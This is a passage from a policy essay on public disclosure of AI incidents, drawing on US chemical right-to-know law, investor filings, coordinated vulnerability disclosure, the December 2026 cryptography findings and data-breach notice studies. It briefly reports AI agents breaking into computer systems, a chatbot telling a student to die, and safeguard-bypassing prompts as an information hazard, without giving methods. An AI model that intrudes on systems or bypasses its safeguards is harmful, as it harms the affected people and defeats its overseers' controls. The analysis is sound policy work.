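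In an emergency, officials warn the neighbours and the plant doesn't have to, so the Act is a version of telling an authority first. But the authority is local and has already planned how to warn people, and the written report becomes public. In 2018 Congress added that when a release could contaminate drinking water, the state commission must promptly tell the state's drinking water agency, which must tell every affected community water system. California, New York and Illinois let officials decide whether to take the equivalent step for AI incidents.

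Plants also report what they store, even if nothing has leaked. By 1 March each year, a plant with enough of a hazardous chemical on site sends the commission, the committee and the fire department a form showing how much it holds and where and how it is stored. The threshold is 10,000 pounds for most chemicals and 500 pounds or less for the most dangerous. Anyone can ask to see the form, and officials have 45 days to respond, though the owner can have officials withhold a chemical's exact location. Each committee must also publish a yearly notice in local newspapers telling residents that these records exist and where to read them.

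### The Toxics Release Inventory

A resident has to ask for the storage forms, but the Toxics Release Inventory is a free national database. It covers more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories. Plants in listed industries must report if they have the equivalent of at least ten full-time staff and, in a year, either make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The thresholds are lower for some especially worrying chemicals. By 1 July each year, plants report how much of each chemical they released into the air, water and land in the previous year, and how much they recycled, treated or burned for energy.

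The EPA's *Celebrating 30 years of Citizens' Right-to-Know* points out that most of these emissions come from routine production, so the inventory mainly records what a plant does on ordinary days. Frank Lautenberg, the senator who co-wrote the law behind it, said that everyone has "a right to know if danger is lurking in their own backyard". On that view, people can ask for this information even if they haven't been harmed.

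The first forms were due on 1 July 1988 and covered 1987, according to an EPA timeline (2015). In April 1989 the EPA (1989) announced the first totals, including 2.7 billion pounds of chemicals released into the air. Congress had required a database that people could reach by computer, and it opened that June. In *EPA Hangs Out Dirty Laundry of 19,278 Industrial Polluters* (1989), the activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News called the database "a fabulous gift from Uncle Sam".

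The plants supply the figures themselves. A senior official must certify each form, but the Act lets a plant use existing data or a reasonable estimate and doesn't require new measurements. A plant that monitors its chimneys poorly can therefore underreport in good faith.

### Trade secrets and citizen suits

A plant may claim only a chemical's specific identity as a trade secret, and it must still state the chemical's general class. Anyone can petition the EPA to overturn the claim, and a plant that makes a frivolous claim can face a $25,000 penalty. A doctor treating someone in an emergency can get the chemical's name from the plant. Companies can't claim trade secrets in notices of a release. This trade secret exemption is far narrower than the one in the three state AI laws.

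The Act also lets private citizens enforce some of its duties. The EPA's *Civil action attorney and court fees, awarding of fines* gives the example of a waste treatment plant that leaks chlorine, tells nobody and refuses to file the written follow-up. Any person can sue the plant in federal court over the missing follow-up. People can also sue over missing storage forms and inventory reports, but only the government can act on the plant's failure to report the leak by telephone. Knowingly failing to give notice of a release is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison for a first offence. By comparison, only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's AI law.

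One appeals court has weakened citizen suits over the Toxics Release Inventory by holding that citizens cannot sue over overdue forms once the company has filed them, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atlantic States Legal Found. v. United Musical Instruments, U.S.A., Inc* (1995). Where that ruling applies, a company can wait until somebody notices that the forms are missing and then file them. The public eventually gets the information, but the company has little reason to provide it on time.

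These rules combine an urgent local warning with a public record. When a chemical leaks, the plant calls officials who can sound a siren, then files a written account that anyone can read. It also reports its ordinary emissions to the database every year. Congress could require both the warning and the record because the neighbours and the wider public needed different information at different times.

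### What reporters can do

Few people will search a government database themselves, but a reporter may do it for them. Davis, in *Toxic Chemicals Data Can Inform Your Community of Risks*, recommends the inventory to members of the Society of Environmental Journalists as a way to find toxic chemicals in a neighbourhood. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, combined data on 25,523 plants with the location and content of newspapers, and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions.

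Reporters can also check what a company says. On the day of the Institute leak, the plant's physician told hospitals that aldicarb oxime, one of the chemicals in the cloud, was a very minor irritant with no long-term effects. By Tuesday the national press was reporting that Union Carbide, in a memo to a congressional subcommittee the year before, had put the substance in the most toxic of four categories. The company held another press conference that day and described the chemical's properties in more detail. A letter from Union Carbide to everyone exposed might have repeated the physician's reassurance.

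Coppock explains why a company's own account tends to lack detail. Its lawyers want to say as little as possible, its communications staff want to say everything quickly and plainly, and its engineers want to wait until they are sure of the cause. The published statement is a compromise among the three, which a reporter does not have to make. OpenAI confirmed its agents' posts on DseWiki only after Reuters reported them.

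The press can also find people whom no company would list. The canvass in Institute found residents who hadn't heard the siren, which the plant's records could not have shown. This advantage may be larger for AI. A police force that trusts its facial recognition software has no list of people the software wrongly matched, because the force believes the matches were right. A newspaper story about one wrongful arrest can lead other defendants, or their lawyers, to ask whether the software played a part in their cases.

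A third argument, plausible but weaker than the other two, is that news also travels through relatives, colleagues and the radio, so it may reach someone who has moved house or throws away letters from companies. But a person who ignores letters may ignore the news as well, and readers can seldom tell from a general story whether it applies to them.

### Where the press falls short

Press coverage can concentrate heavily on a few cases. *Coverage of National Priority List sites by the print media* (Mohr, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) examined 415 articles about badly polluted sites that three large American newspapers published between 1982 and 1984. The study covered more than 850 sites, but 201 of the articles mentioned at least one of just five sites.

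Heavy coverage did not necessarily help the people living near a site, either. The Stringfellow Acid Pits, a waste dump in California, appeared in 69 articles, mostly because of a political scandal over the government's clean-up programme. Only 15 of those articles even mentioned the place or its pollutants. None described what the contamination meant for the community of Glen Avon, where it may have reached the private wells of nearly 10,000 residents.

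Mohr and colleagues found that neither race nor income predicted newspaper coverage across the whole sample. When they analysed each newspaper separately, sites with more Hispanic or nonwhite residents received more articles. Three newspapers over three years are too few to settle whether the press neglects poor or minority neighbourhoods, but the findings do suggest that a political scandal or a famous name can attract more attention than the number of people at risk. For AI, *Whose Risks Count?* cautions that the news-based incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

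Reporters also make mistakes. Union Carbide's first statements named two chemicals in the cloud, but the press wrote almost entirely about aldicarb oxime. Later that week a reporter accused the company of covering up the other chemical. Many people in the valley thought the national press had treated the company unfairly because of Bhopal, and they considered the local papers fairer and better informed.

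The press can also be slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Scores Hurt by Leaking Chemicals* described a yellowish cloud 200 yards wide, but Coppock's earliest record of calls from national news organisations is for one o'clock that afternoon, more than three hours after the leak began. Software faults are harder to see, so the average delay of 170 days that Abraham and colleagues calculated for autonomous vehicle incidents is probably a better guide to how long the press takes in such cases.

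Finally, it can be cruel for people to learn from a headline that they have been harmed. A newspaper can't break the news privately or answer a family's questions, and its account may be wrong. Publicity can also cost people living nearby money. Mohr and colleagues cite one study in which publicity about polluted sites lowered nearby house prices, although a later study found that newspaper articles raised prices slightly, perhaps because buyers expected a clean-up.

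These weaknesses matter most when the press is the only channel, because news coverage is a poor substitute for a direct warning such as a siren or a doctor's telephone call. Delay and patchy coverage do less harm when the press serves as a check on those warnings, since even occasional scrutiny gives a company reason to be accurate.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission already have to describe some of their AI risks in public. Their filings must cover "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and a company can be liable for misleading statements. In theory, these filings could also inform the people an AI system harms, because harm to others often leads to lawsuits, fines or lost sales for the company.

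In November 2026 *Whose Risks Count?* tested that theory. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026 in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model agreed closely with a human coder.

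The researchers then compared what each company had disclosed before an incident with what it disclosed in its next regular filing. For example, two incidents from November 2024 involved Google's parent company, Alphabet. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings mentioned that type of risk both before and after the incident, so the researchers counted it as covered. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Neither filing mentioned that type of risk, so the researchers counted the incident as missed.

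Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved a registered company, and 1,901 of those had filings on both sides of the event.

| When the company's filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the event nor in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. In response to another 23 incidents, companies revised a warning to mention the technology, product or harm concerned. Most other warnings stayed the same or changed only in general terms.

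Companies' disclosures depended heavily on who had been hurt. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They missed 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. Fraud helps explain why. When criminals run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, the victims lose money but the platform usually doesn't. The filings missed 42% of fraud incidents.

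The size of the company may matter too, because an injury that ends a warehouse worker's career may be too small to concern an investor in Amazon. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72.

Counting half of the incidents as disclosed is generous, because a general sentence about a type of risk was enough to qualify. Even when the researchers accepted a warning about any AI harm, 26% of incidents were still missed. The share missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but much of this improvement came from companies adding general warnings, which give an injured person very little information.

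The 1.7% figure counts only reports in securities filings, so it excludes incidents that a company disclosed only on its website or by writing to every victim. It does not prove concealment, since every incident in the sample was already in a public database. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study does show that a disclosure rule written for investors mostly yields information for investors. The chemical law avoids this problem because a plant's duty to report depends on the weight of the chemical, regardless of its importance to shareholders.

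### An AI version of the chemical law

Several groups, including the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, have supported a national database of AI incidents in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could voluntarily report near misses and operational failures. According to the article, the database would help companies and the government learn from incidents, but the article doesn't mention a right for the public to search it.

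Dixon and Frase also want a core of compulsory reporting, partly because voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Their system would accept reports in a standard format from the public, journalists and watchdog groups as well. At present, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC classify harm differently, which makes their records hard to combine. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

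A law modelled on the 1986 Act would need a list of reportable events, because companies can't comply reliably with a duty to report anything important. The list could start with a death, a wrongful arrest based on a face match, medical software that gives wrong results to more than a set number of patients, and an agent that enters someone else's computer system. Each event would need its own threshold, because AI harms can't all be measured in one unit, as chemicals can by weight.

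An AI law could copy several of the Act's rules. Congress started from existing lists of chemicals. It set the inventory's first threshold for making or processing a chemical at 75,000 pounds and lowered it to 25,000 over two years. It also gave the EPA 30 days to set the planning thresholds, and any substance without one by then would have had a threshold of two pounds, which was a good way to discourage delay. Since no list will foresee every harm, the Act lets anyone petition to add a chemical to the inventory, and the EPA has 180 days to begin doing so or explain its refusal.

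A fixed list would also partly answer an objection from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. He told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce information of little use, and he preferred a focus on critical incidents. He also worries that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that a company which reports incidents and learns from them will have evidence that it acted reasonably. That may help a careful company, but a public register would also show some victims whom to sue, and its supporters should admit that this is part of its purpose.

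The law would also need someone to receive the urgent call. A local committee suits a gas cloud that drifts over one town, but a faulty hiring system may harm people anywhere. Most AI incidents would be better reported to a body that knows the sector, such as a health authority for medical software or an equality commission for hiring tools. A town could still have a local contact for physical dangers, such as a fault in driverless taxis. Whoever takes the call should be required to pass the warning on, as American officials are when a chemical threatens drinking water.

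The public register would then hold the written account. A useful entry would name the company, product and version, give the dates and the number of people affected, and tell those people what to do next. It would leave out the victims' names. Companies could correct an entry as they learned more, as chemical plants do with their follow-up notices.

Such a register would still leave many readers unsure whether an incident concerned them. A patient who reads that one version of a scan-reading program missed tumours in March also needs to know whether the local hospital was using it then. The chemical law addresses this problem by requiring plants to list what they store before anything leaks. Hospitals, employers and public agencies could similarly list the AI systems they use for important decisions, with the dates of use. Compiling this inventory would be tedious, but people could use it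 to check whether a reported incident might have affected them.

The register would have to leave out, at least for a time, details that could help someone repeat an attack. Congress restricted some chemical accident data in 1999 over fears of misuse. The trade secret rules in the 1986 Act suggest a sensible default, in which a company may withhold a specific fact if it can justify doing so but must publish the rest of the entry.

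## The case for holding information back

A public register that explained exactly how an AI agent got into a company's computers could help someone else repeat the break-in. People who worry about this would rather give the full account to those who can fix the problem before giving it to everyone else. They seldom object to telling victims that something went wrong.

### Information hazards

The usual term for this worry, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom lists about thirty types, and a few apply directly to incident reports.

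A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an AI incident, the equivalent might be the exact wording that bypassed a chatbot's safeguards. Someone could copy that wording without understanding why it worked.

An "idea hazard" is a general idea that creates risk when it spreads, even without technical details. Bostrom points out that merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to try to build one. Similarly, if a company announces that its model has found a way past a common security measure, every team with a comparable model learns that looking for one is worth funding.

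An "attention hazard" can arise even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and can't easily tell which would work, so a report that singles out an especially weak point helps them choose. A regulator could create this hazard by compiling scattered news stories into a ranking of the most easily fooled systems.

Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude it is valuable. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, made it a bestseller. Bostrom doesn't try to assess how serious these hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of information, so a company that cites his paper to justify silence still has to show which fact is dangerous and to whom.

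### Worst cases in a reading room

American chemical law has dealt with this problem for more than 25 years. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must file risk management plans with the EPA. In these plans, they estimate how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach in the worst case and how many people live within that distance. These scenarios describe possible accidents, unlike the inventory created under the 1986 Act, which records the chemicals plants release.

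The first plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA had intended to put them online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a terrorist could use a searchable national list to rank targets by the number of people at risk. The EPA agreed in late 1998 not to post the scenarios, but anyone could still have requested the whole database under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it themselves.

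Congress closed that route in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The Act blocked such requests for a year while the government weighed the terrorism risk against the benefits of public access and wrote permanent rules. Under the rules of August 2000, people can read the scenarios in at least 50 federal reading rooms around the country. Visitors must show identification and may take notes but not make copies. Each visitor can view the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, plus any that could affect the area where the visitor lives or works.

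The compromise makes sense because a national list is more dangerous than any single entry in it. The EPA also set up a service that let people ask whether a particular address might fall inside a plant's danger zone. A resident needs only one answer, whereas a terrorist would have to test thousands of addresses to rebuild the ranking. A register of AI incidents could work the same way, for example by letting patients enter the hospital and date of a scan to find out whether faulty software had read it.

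The main objection to the reading rooms is that they hide the danger without reducing it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a sewage plant in Washington, DC, reduced the danger by replacing its chlorine gas with a safer chemical within about eight weeks. Neighbours who don't know the worst case are less likely to demand such a change.

The dispute began over worst-case scenarios, which could be used to rank plants by how many people could die, but has since spread to accident histories, which are much less useful to terrorists and much more useful to people living nearby. In 2024 the EPA issued a rule that entitled people living within six miles of a plant to request information about its chemicals and past accidents. It also opened an online tool that showed parts of the risk management plans but left out the restricted scenarios. Industry groups called the tool a security risk and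 asked the new administration to close it. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and it took the tool down that spring.

### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers have a more flexible arrangement, because any secrecy is temporary. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) distinguishes full disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw immediately tells the public everything, from coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the software's maker privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix.

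The finder usually sets the deadline at the start. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles such reports, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to produce a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix.

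Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder. They object to relying on secrecy, because the flaw remains and somebody else may find it. Publishing the flaw also lets other designers avoid the same mistake.

Studies of software flaws support both delaying publication and setting a deadline for it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This is a good reason to limit how long vendors can keep flaws secret.

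Publication also attracts attackers. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited in secret for an average of 312 days. After publication, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. That is the largest increase in a small sample, and it starts from a very low base because secret attacks tend to have few targets. Still, although secrecy left the earlier victims without warning, publication exposed everyone who was slow to install the fix to many more attacks.

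Even a fix can reveal a flaw, since attackers can compare the old software with the new. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked when a maker patched a flaw that nobody had yet publicised, and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced the number of attacks. The dangerous period for users therefore runs from the release of a fix to its installation, and withholding the technical details for a few more weeks can help protect them during it.

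Giving developers time to fix a flaw before it is published suits some AI systems better than others. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user at once, so it barely has to wait for users to install the fix and can publish sooner. When people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't repair or recall their copies. Some weaknesses exist in many companies' models, so telling one developer doesn't protect the others' users. When a weakness has no known fix and nobody expects one within 90 days, a 90-day deadline means little, but the lack of a fix is also a reason to tell users promptly what they should stop doing.

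### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, working independently, each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help to secure the internet when they tested models they had not yet released. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

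No one is known to have suffered harm, so by the OECD's definition this was at most a hazard. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics intended to resist quantum computers.

Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. Publishing those methods and withholding the later ones is consistent with coordinated disclosure, because only the later ones could put working systems at risk.

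The government knew about the companies' work months before the public did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

In a public notice on 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the government and protects its classified systems, told the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agencies did not identify the weaknesses.

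Within hours of the NSA's advisory, outsiders started working out which methods were affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the new guidance with the agency's standing recommendations and named the methods he thought were probably affected. Whether or not he was right, it is hard to tell people which methods to replace without suggesting which ones are weak.

Others offered their own guesses, and the agencies' brevity caused problems. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries that frightened organisations will take down important systems by rushing their upgrades.

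Soghoian, an independent security expert, also questions who was told. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's guidance the day it appeared, and the head of one, Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed, while Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, was trying to infer unstated details from a public document. Coordinated disclosure works by telling the people who have to make the repair, many of whom in this case are volunteers or academics. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He understands that those who know the details are now sworn to secrecy.

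Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts the case for careful disclosure but not for slower research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She agrees that people may need time to assess a discovery and protect the systems it threatens. But she argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their statement.

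Her distinction matters because the NSA may be trying to control the research as well as the findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on two unnamed sources, describes proposals to require security clearances and give the agency a first look at significant results. The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at the NSA's request, though VandeHei could not establish whether all three had. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research.

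Because others may find the same weaknesses, the case for long secrecy is weaker, but the case for a short delay in disclosure is stronger. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third may soon do the same. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and organisations with less money and expertise will probably take longer. A few months' head start is therefore valuable, provided the people who need to make repairs know enough to use it.

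The companies have a weaker reason for withholding the dates of discovery than for withholding the methods. Dates might help a rival estimate how quickly it could repeat the work, but they are far less useful to an attacker. Without the dates, nobody outside the companies can check that they reported "promptly".

### Privacy, police work and imitation

Some details should stay private even if no attacker could use them. A report that a hospital's software misdiagnosed a teenager with a rare disease may identify the patient to everyone in a small town.

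*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents that draws on 23 experts, separates the evidence a company should keep from the information it should disclose. An attacker might provoke an incident hoping that the resulting report would expose the company's confidential information.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying a report's level of detail depending on whether it is for the public, people trying to reproduce the incident or a court. Standardised reports would replace narrative with categories broad enough to cover many incidents. But the broader the category, the less a patient can learn from it about whether the same program read her scan. She would also need a direct notice, and protecting her privacy doesn't require keeping her own records from her.

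Evidence can also be lost during a delay. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may not be long enough to catch an attack that develops slowly. An authority that lets a company delay telling the public should therefore order it to preserve the logs.

Police sometimes ask for silence so that a suspect doesn't flee or destroy evidence. In the Californian breach of 2002, this meant that state employees lost two weeks in which they could have been watching their bank accounts. US securities rules limit such delays. A listed company normally has four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding that it is material. The attorney general can postpone this by up to 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay then ends unless the attorney general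 decides to extend it, so an official outside the company is responsible for how long it lasts.

Publicity can also inspire imitation, which Bostrom would class as a "template hazard". The evidence is clearest for suicide. A meta-analysis in the *BMJ* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) found that suicides rose by 13% after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect. The evidence is more mixed for mass shootings. Towers and colleagues (2015) estimated that a mass killing raises the chance of another for about 13 days, but other researchers have not found this pattern.

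These findings justify withholding the details of a violent plan, but not the company's role in what happened. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI could have withheld the chat logs that a magazine later published, but still explained why its reviewers did not call the police.

### Splitting the notice

A notice about an incident can contain up to four pieces of information: that it happened, who is affected, what they should do, and how it was done. The risks of disclosing each are very different, but debates about secrecy often treat them all the same way.

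| Case | That it happened | Who is affected | What to do | How it was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses tumours on scans | Safe to publish | Tell patients privately | Safe to publish | Usually safe, as there is no attack to copy |
| An agent breaks in through an unrepaired flaw | Usually safe once the intruder is out | Tell customers privately | Usually safe to publish | Dangerous until others with the same flaw can repair it |
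| A chemical plant's worst-case accident | The danger is often known locally | Risky as a national ranking, much safer by address | Safe to publish | Dangerous if it explains how to cause the accident |
| The December cryptography findings | Some risk, because it invites a search | Narrows the search | May reveal which methods are weak | Most dangerous |

In most of these cases, the main danger is in revealing the method, which is also what victims least need to know. Hugging Face could tell its users in July to replace their access tokens, and they could do so without knowing how the agents had got in. An accident such as the faulty scans is different, because explaining the cause helps other hospitals and is of very little use to criminals.

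Project Zero's practice suggests that it is usually safe to disclose that a flaw has been reported. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the company and product affected and when the deadline expires. It leaves out technical details that would help an attacker. People who rely on the product then know that a repair should be coming, and the maker is aware that they are waiting for it.

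In exceptional cases, revealing even the bare fact of an incident is dangerous. If an intruder is still inside a hospital's network, a public announcement warns the intruder, who may then hide, wipe the logs or do as much damage as possible before losing access. The hospital should first call the people who can shut the intruder out, on a line the intruder can't monitor. The risk usually lasts days, so it can't justify months of silence.

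A private letter can do harm too. If an addiction clinic writes to a patient about a fault in its software, whoever opens the envelope learns that the patient attended the clinic. The patient still needs to know, but the clinic should use a plain envelope or a contact method the patient has chosen.

The hardest exception is a discovery that others would race to repeat if they knew about it. Careful wording can't remove that risk, because the dangerous information is that the thing can be done. An authority might still be able to give advice without the reason, as software makers routinely do when they ask people to install an update without explaining what it repairs. This works when the advice takes little effort or money to follow. Few organisations would spend millions replacing their encryption years early unless someone told them why.

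## Whether notices reach people and help them

A letter about an AI incident has practical value only if the recipient reads it, understands it and can do something about the harm. Even then, a news story might have worked just as well. The best evidence comes from data breaches, because American companies have been sending breach letters since 2003 and researchers have studied who gets them, how companies write them and what recipients do next.

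### Who hears about a breach, and from whom

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 2,038 American adults for RAND, a research organisation. About 44% remembered ever receiving a breach notice. Of those, 56% had first learned of the breach from the company's notice. The other 44% already knew, usually from the media (28%) or a third party such as a bank (16%), so the notice could at most add that their own data was involved.

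Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) recruited 413 people online for *Now I'm a bit angry*. They checked participants' email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a public database of breached accounts, rather than relying on people to remember a notice. The database listed at least one breach for 73% of the participants. The researchers showed each of these people up to three of the breaches. In 74% of the 792 responses, the person had not known about the breach.

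The person had definitely known about the breach in only 143 responses. They had learned of it from the breached organisation in 45 of these, from a notification service in another 45, and from the news in 17. The organisation had therefore informed people in about 6% of all responses, and news coverage in about 2%.

The two studies differ so much partly because of how they chose the breaches. RAND asked about breaches that people remembered being told about, at a time when breaches at Target and other well-known companies were in the news. Mayer and colleagues started from a database in which gaming companies were the most common victims. Many of those breaches exposed little more than email addresses and passwords, so the companies may not have had a legal duty to notify anyone.

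News coverage of even famous breaches may reach fewer people than RAND's figures suggest. In *What breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2021) examined people's web browsing records and found that only 16% had visited a page about any of six widely publicised security incidents. Few had read about an incident even when it had probably affected them. Browsing records would miss anyone who heard about an incident on television or from friends.

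Direct notice is therefore most useful when an incident would otherwise get little attention. Reporters were likely to investigate the Tumbler Ridge killer's use of ChatGPT anyway, but a month of misread scans at one hospital might never appear in a newspaper.

### How companies write the letters

People can receive a notice and still be unsure what happened. In *You 'Might' Be Affected* (2019), Zou, Danino and colleagues analysed a random sample of 161 notices that companies sent to American consumers in the first half of 2018, taken from a database kept by Maryland's attorney general. On a standard readability scale, 97% were difficult or fairly difficult. The median notice was 1,575 words long and would take about six minutes to read.

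In 70% of the notices, the company used words such as "may" or "likely" that obscured whether the breach had affected the recipient. In 40%, it said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. More than a third gave no date for the breach, so readers couldn't tell how long their data had been exposed.

The companies offered plenty of advice but arranged it badly. The median notice recommended eight actions, and one recommended sixteen. A credit freeze is one of the most effective because it stops a thief from opening new accounts in the victim's name. An adviser told CBS News that credit monitoring, by comparison, only "tells you what happened". Yet 73% of the notices listed the freeze as one of many options in an appendix.

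Zou and colleagues did not test how recipients responded, so their study can't show how much the bad writing matters. Notices don't seem to have improved since. Nearly all breached companies used to give details of the breach, but only 30% did in 2025, according to a report by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, summarised in Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2026).

### What recipients do

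In RAND's survey, 51% of those who had received a notice said they changed a password or PIN after the most recent one, and 22% said they did nothing. Of those offered free credit monitoring or similar help, 62% said they accepted. That figure is probably too high, since respondents may misremember or want to seem prudent, and an official at Experian, which sells such services, has said that often fewer than 10% of people sign up.

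People seem especially slow to take the most useful step, freezing their credit. Zou and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit agency, which exposed the records of almost half the US population. Ten days after the breach, fewer than 1% had frozen their credit.

Mayer and colleagues found that the odds of having acted in response to a breach were almost 400 times higher among people who already knew about it. Much of that difference is true by definition, since nobody can respond to a breach they have never heard of. Among those who did know, 61% had changed a password and 22% had done nothing, which matches the share who did nothing in RAND's survey.

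None of these studies compares people who got a letter with similar people who only saw the news. The closest is a study by Mikhed and Vogan, cited by Zou and colleagues, which found that clear evidence of being personally affected encouraged people to sign up for fraud protection. A newspaper can rarely provide that evidence, and a letter that relies on words like "may" and "likely" doesn't either.

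### Whether notices reduce the harm

The best-known evidence that notification works is about state data breach disclosure laws. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, could compare changes in identity theft complaints after a state adopted a law with changes elsewhere. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, by which time 45 states had a law. After adjusting for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud, they concluded that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

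In an earlier version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. They also found that complaints were about 3% lower a year after a law took effect, but not significantly different after six or eighteen months. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. The evidence suggests a real but small effect that may not last.

Even that effect may not come from the letters. A notification law can reduce identity theft because recipients protect themselves or because companies improve their security to avoid sending notices, and the study measured the combined effect. Many of the laws also do more than require letters. According to a later legal study quoted in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, scholars have treated the laws as simply informing consumers, although the laws also differ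 in what companies must tell regulators and in who can enforce them.

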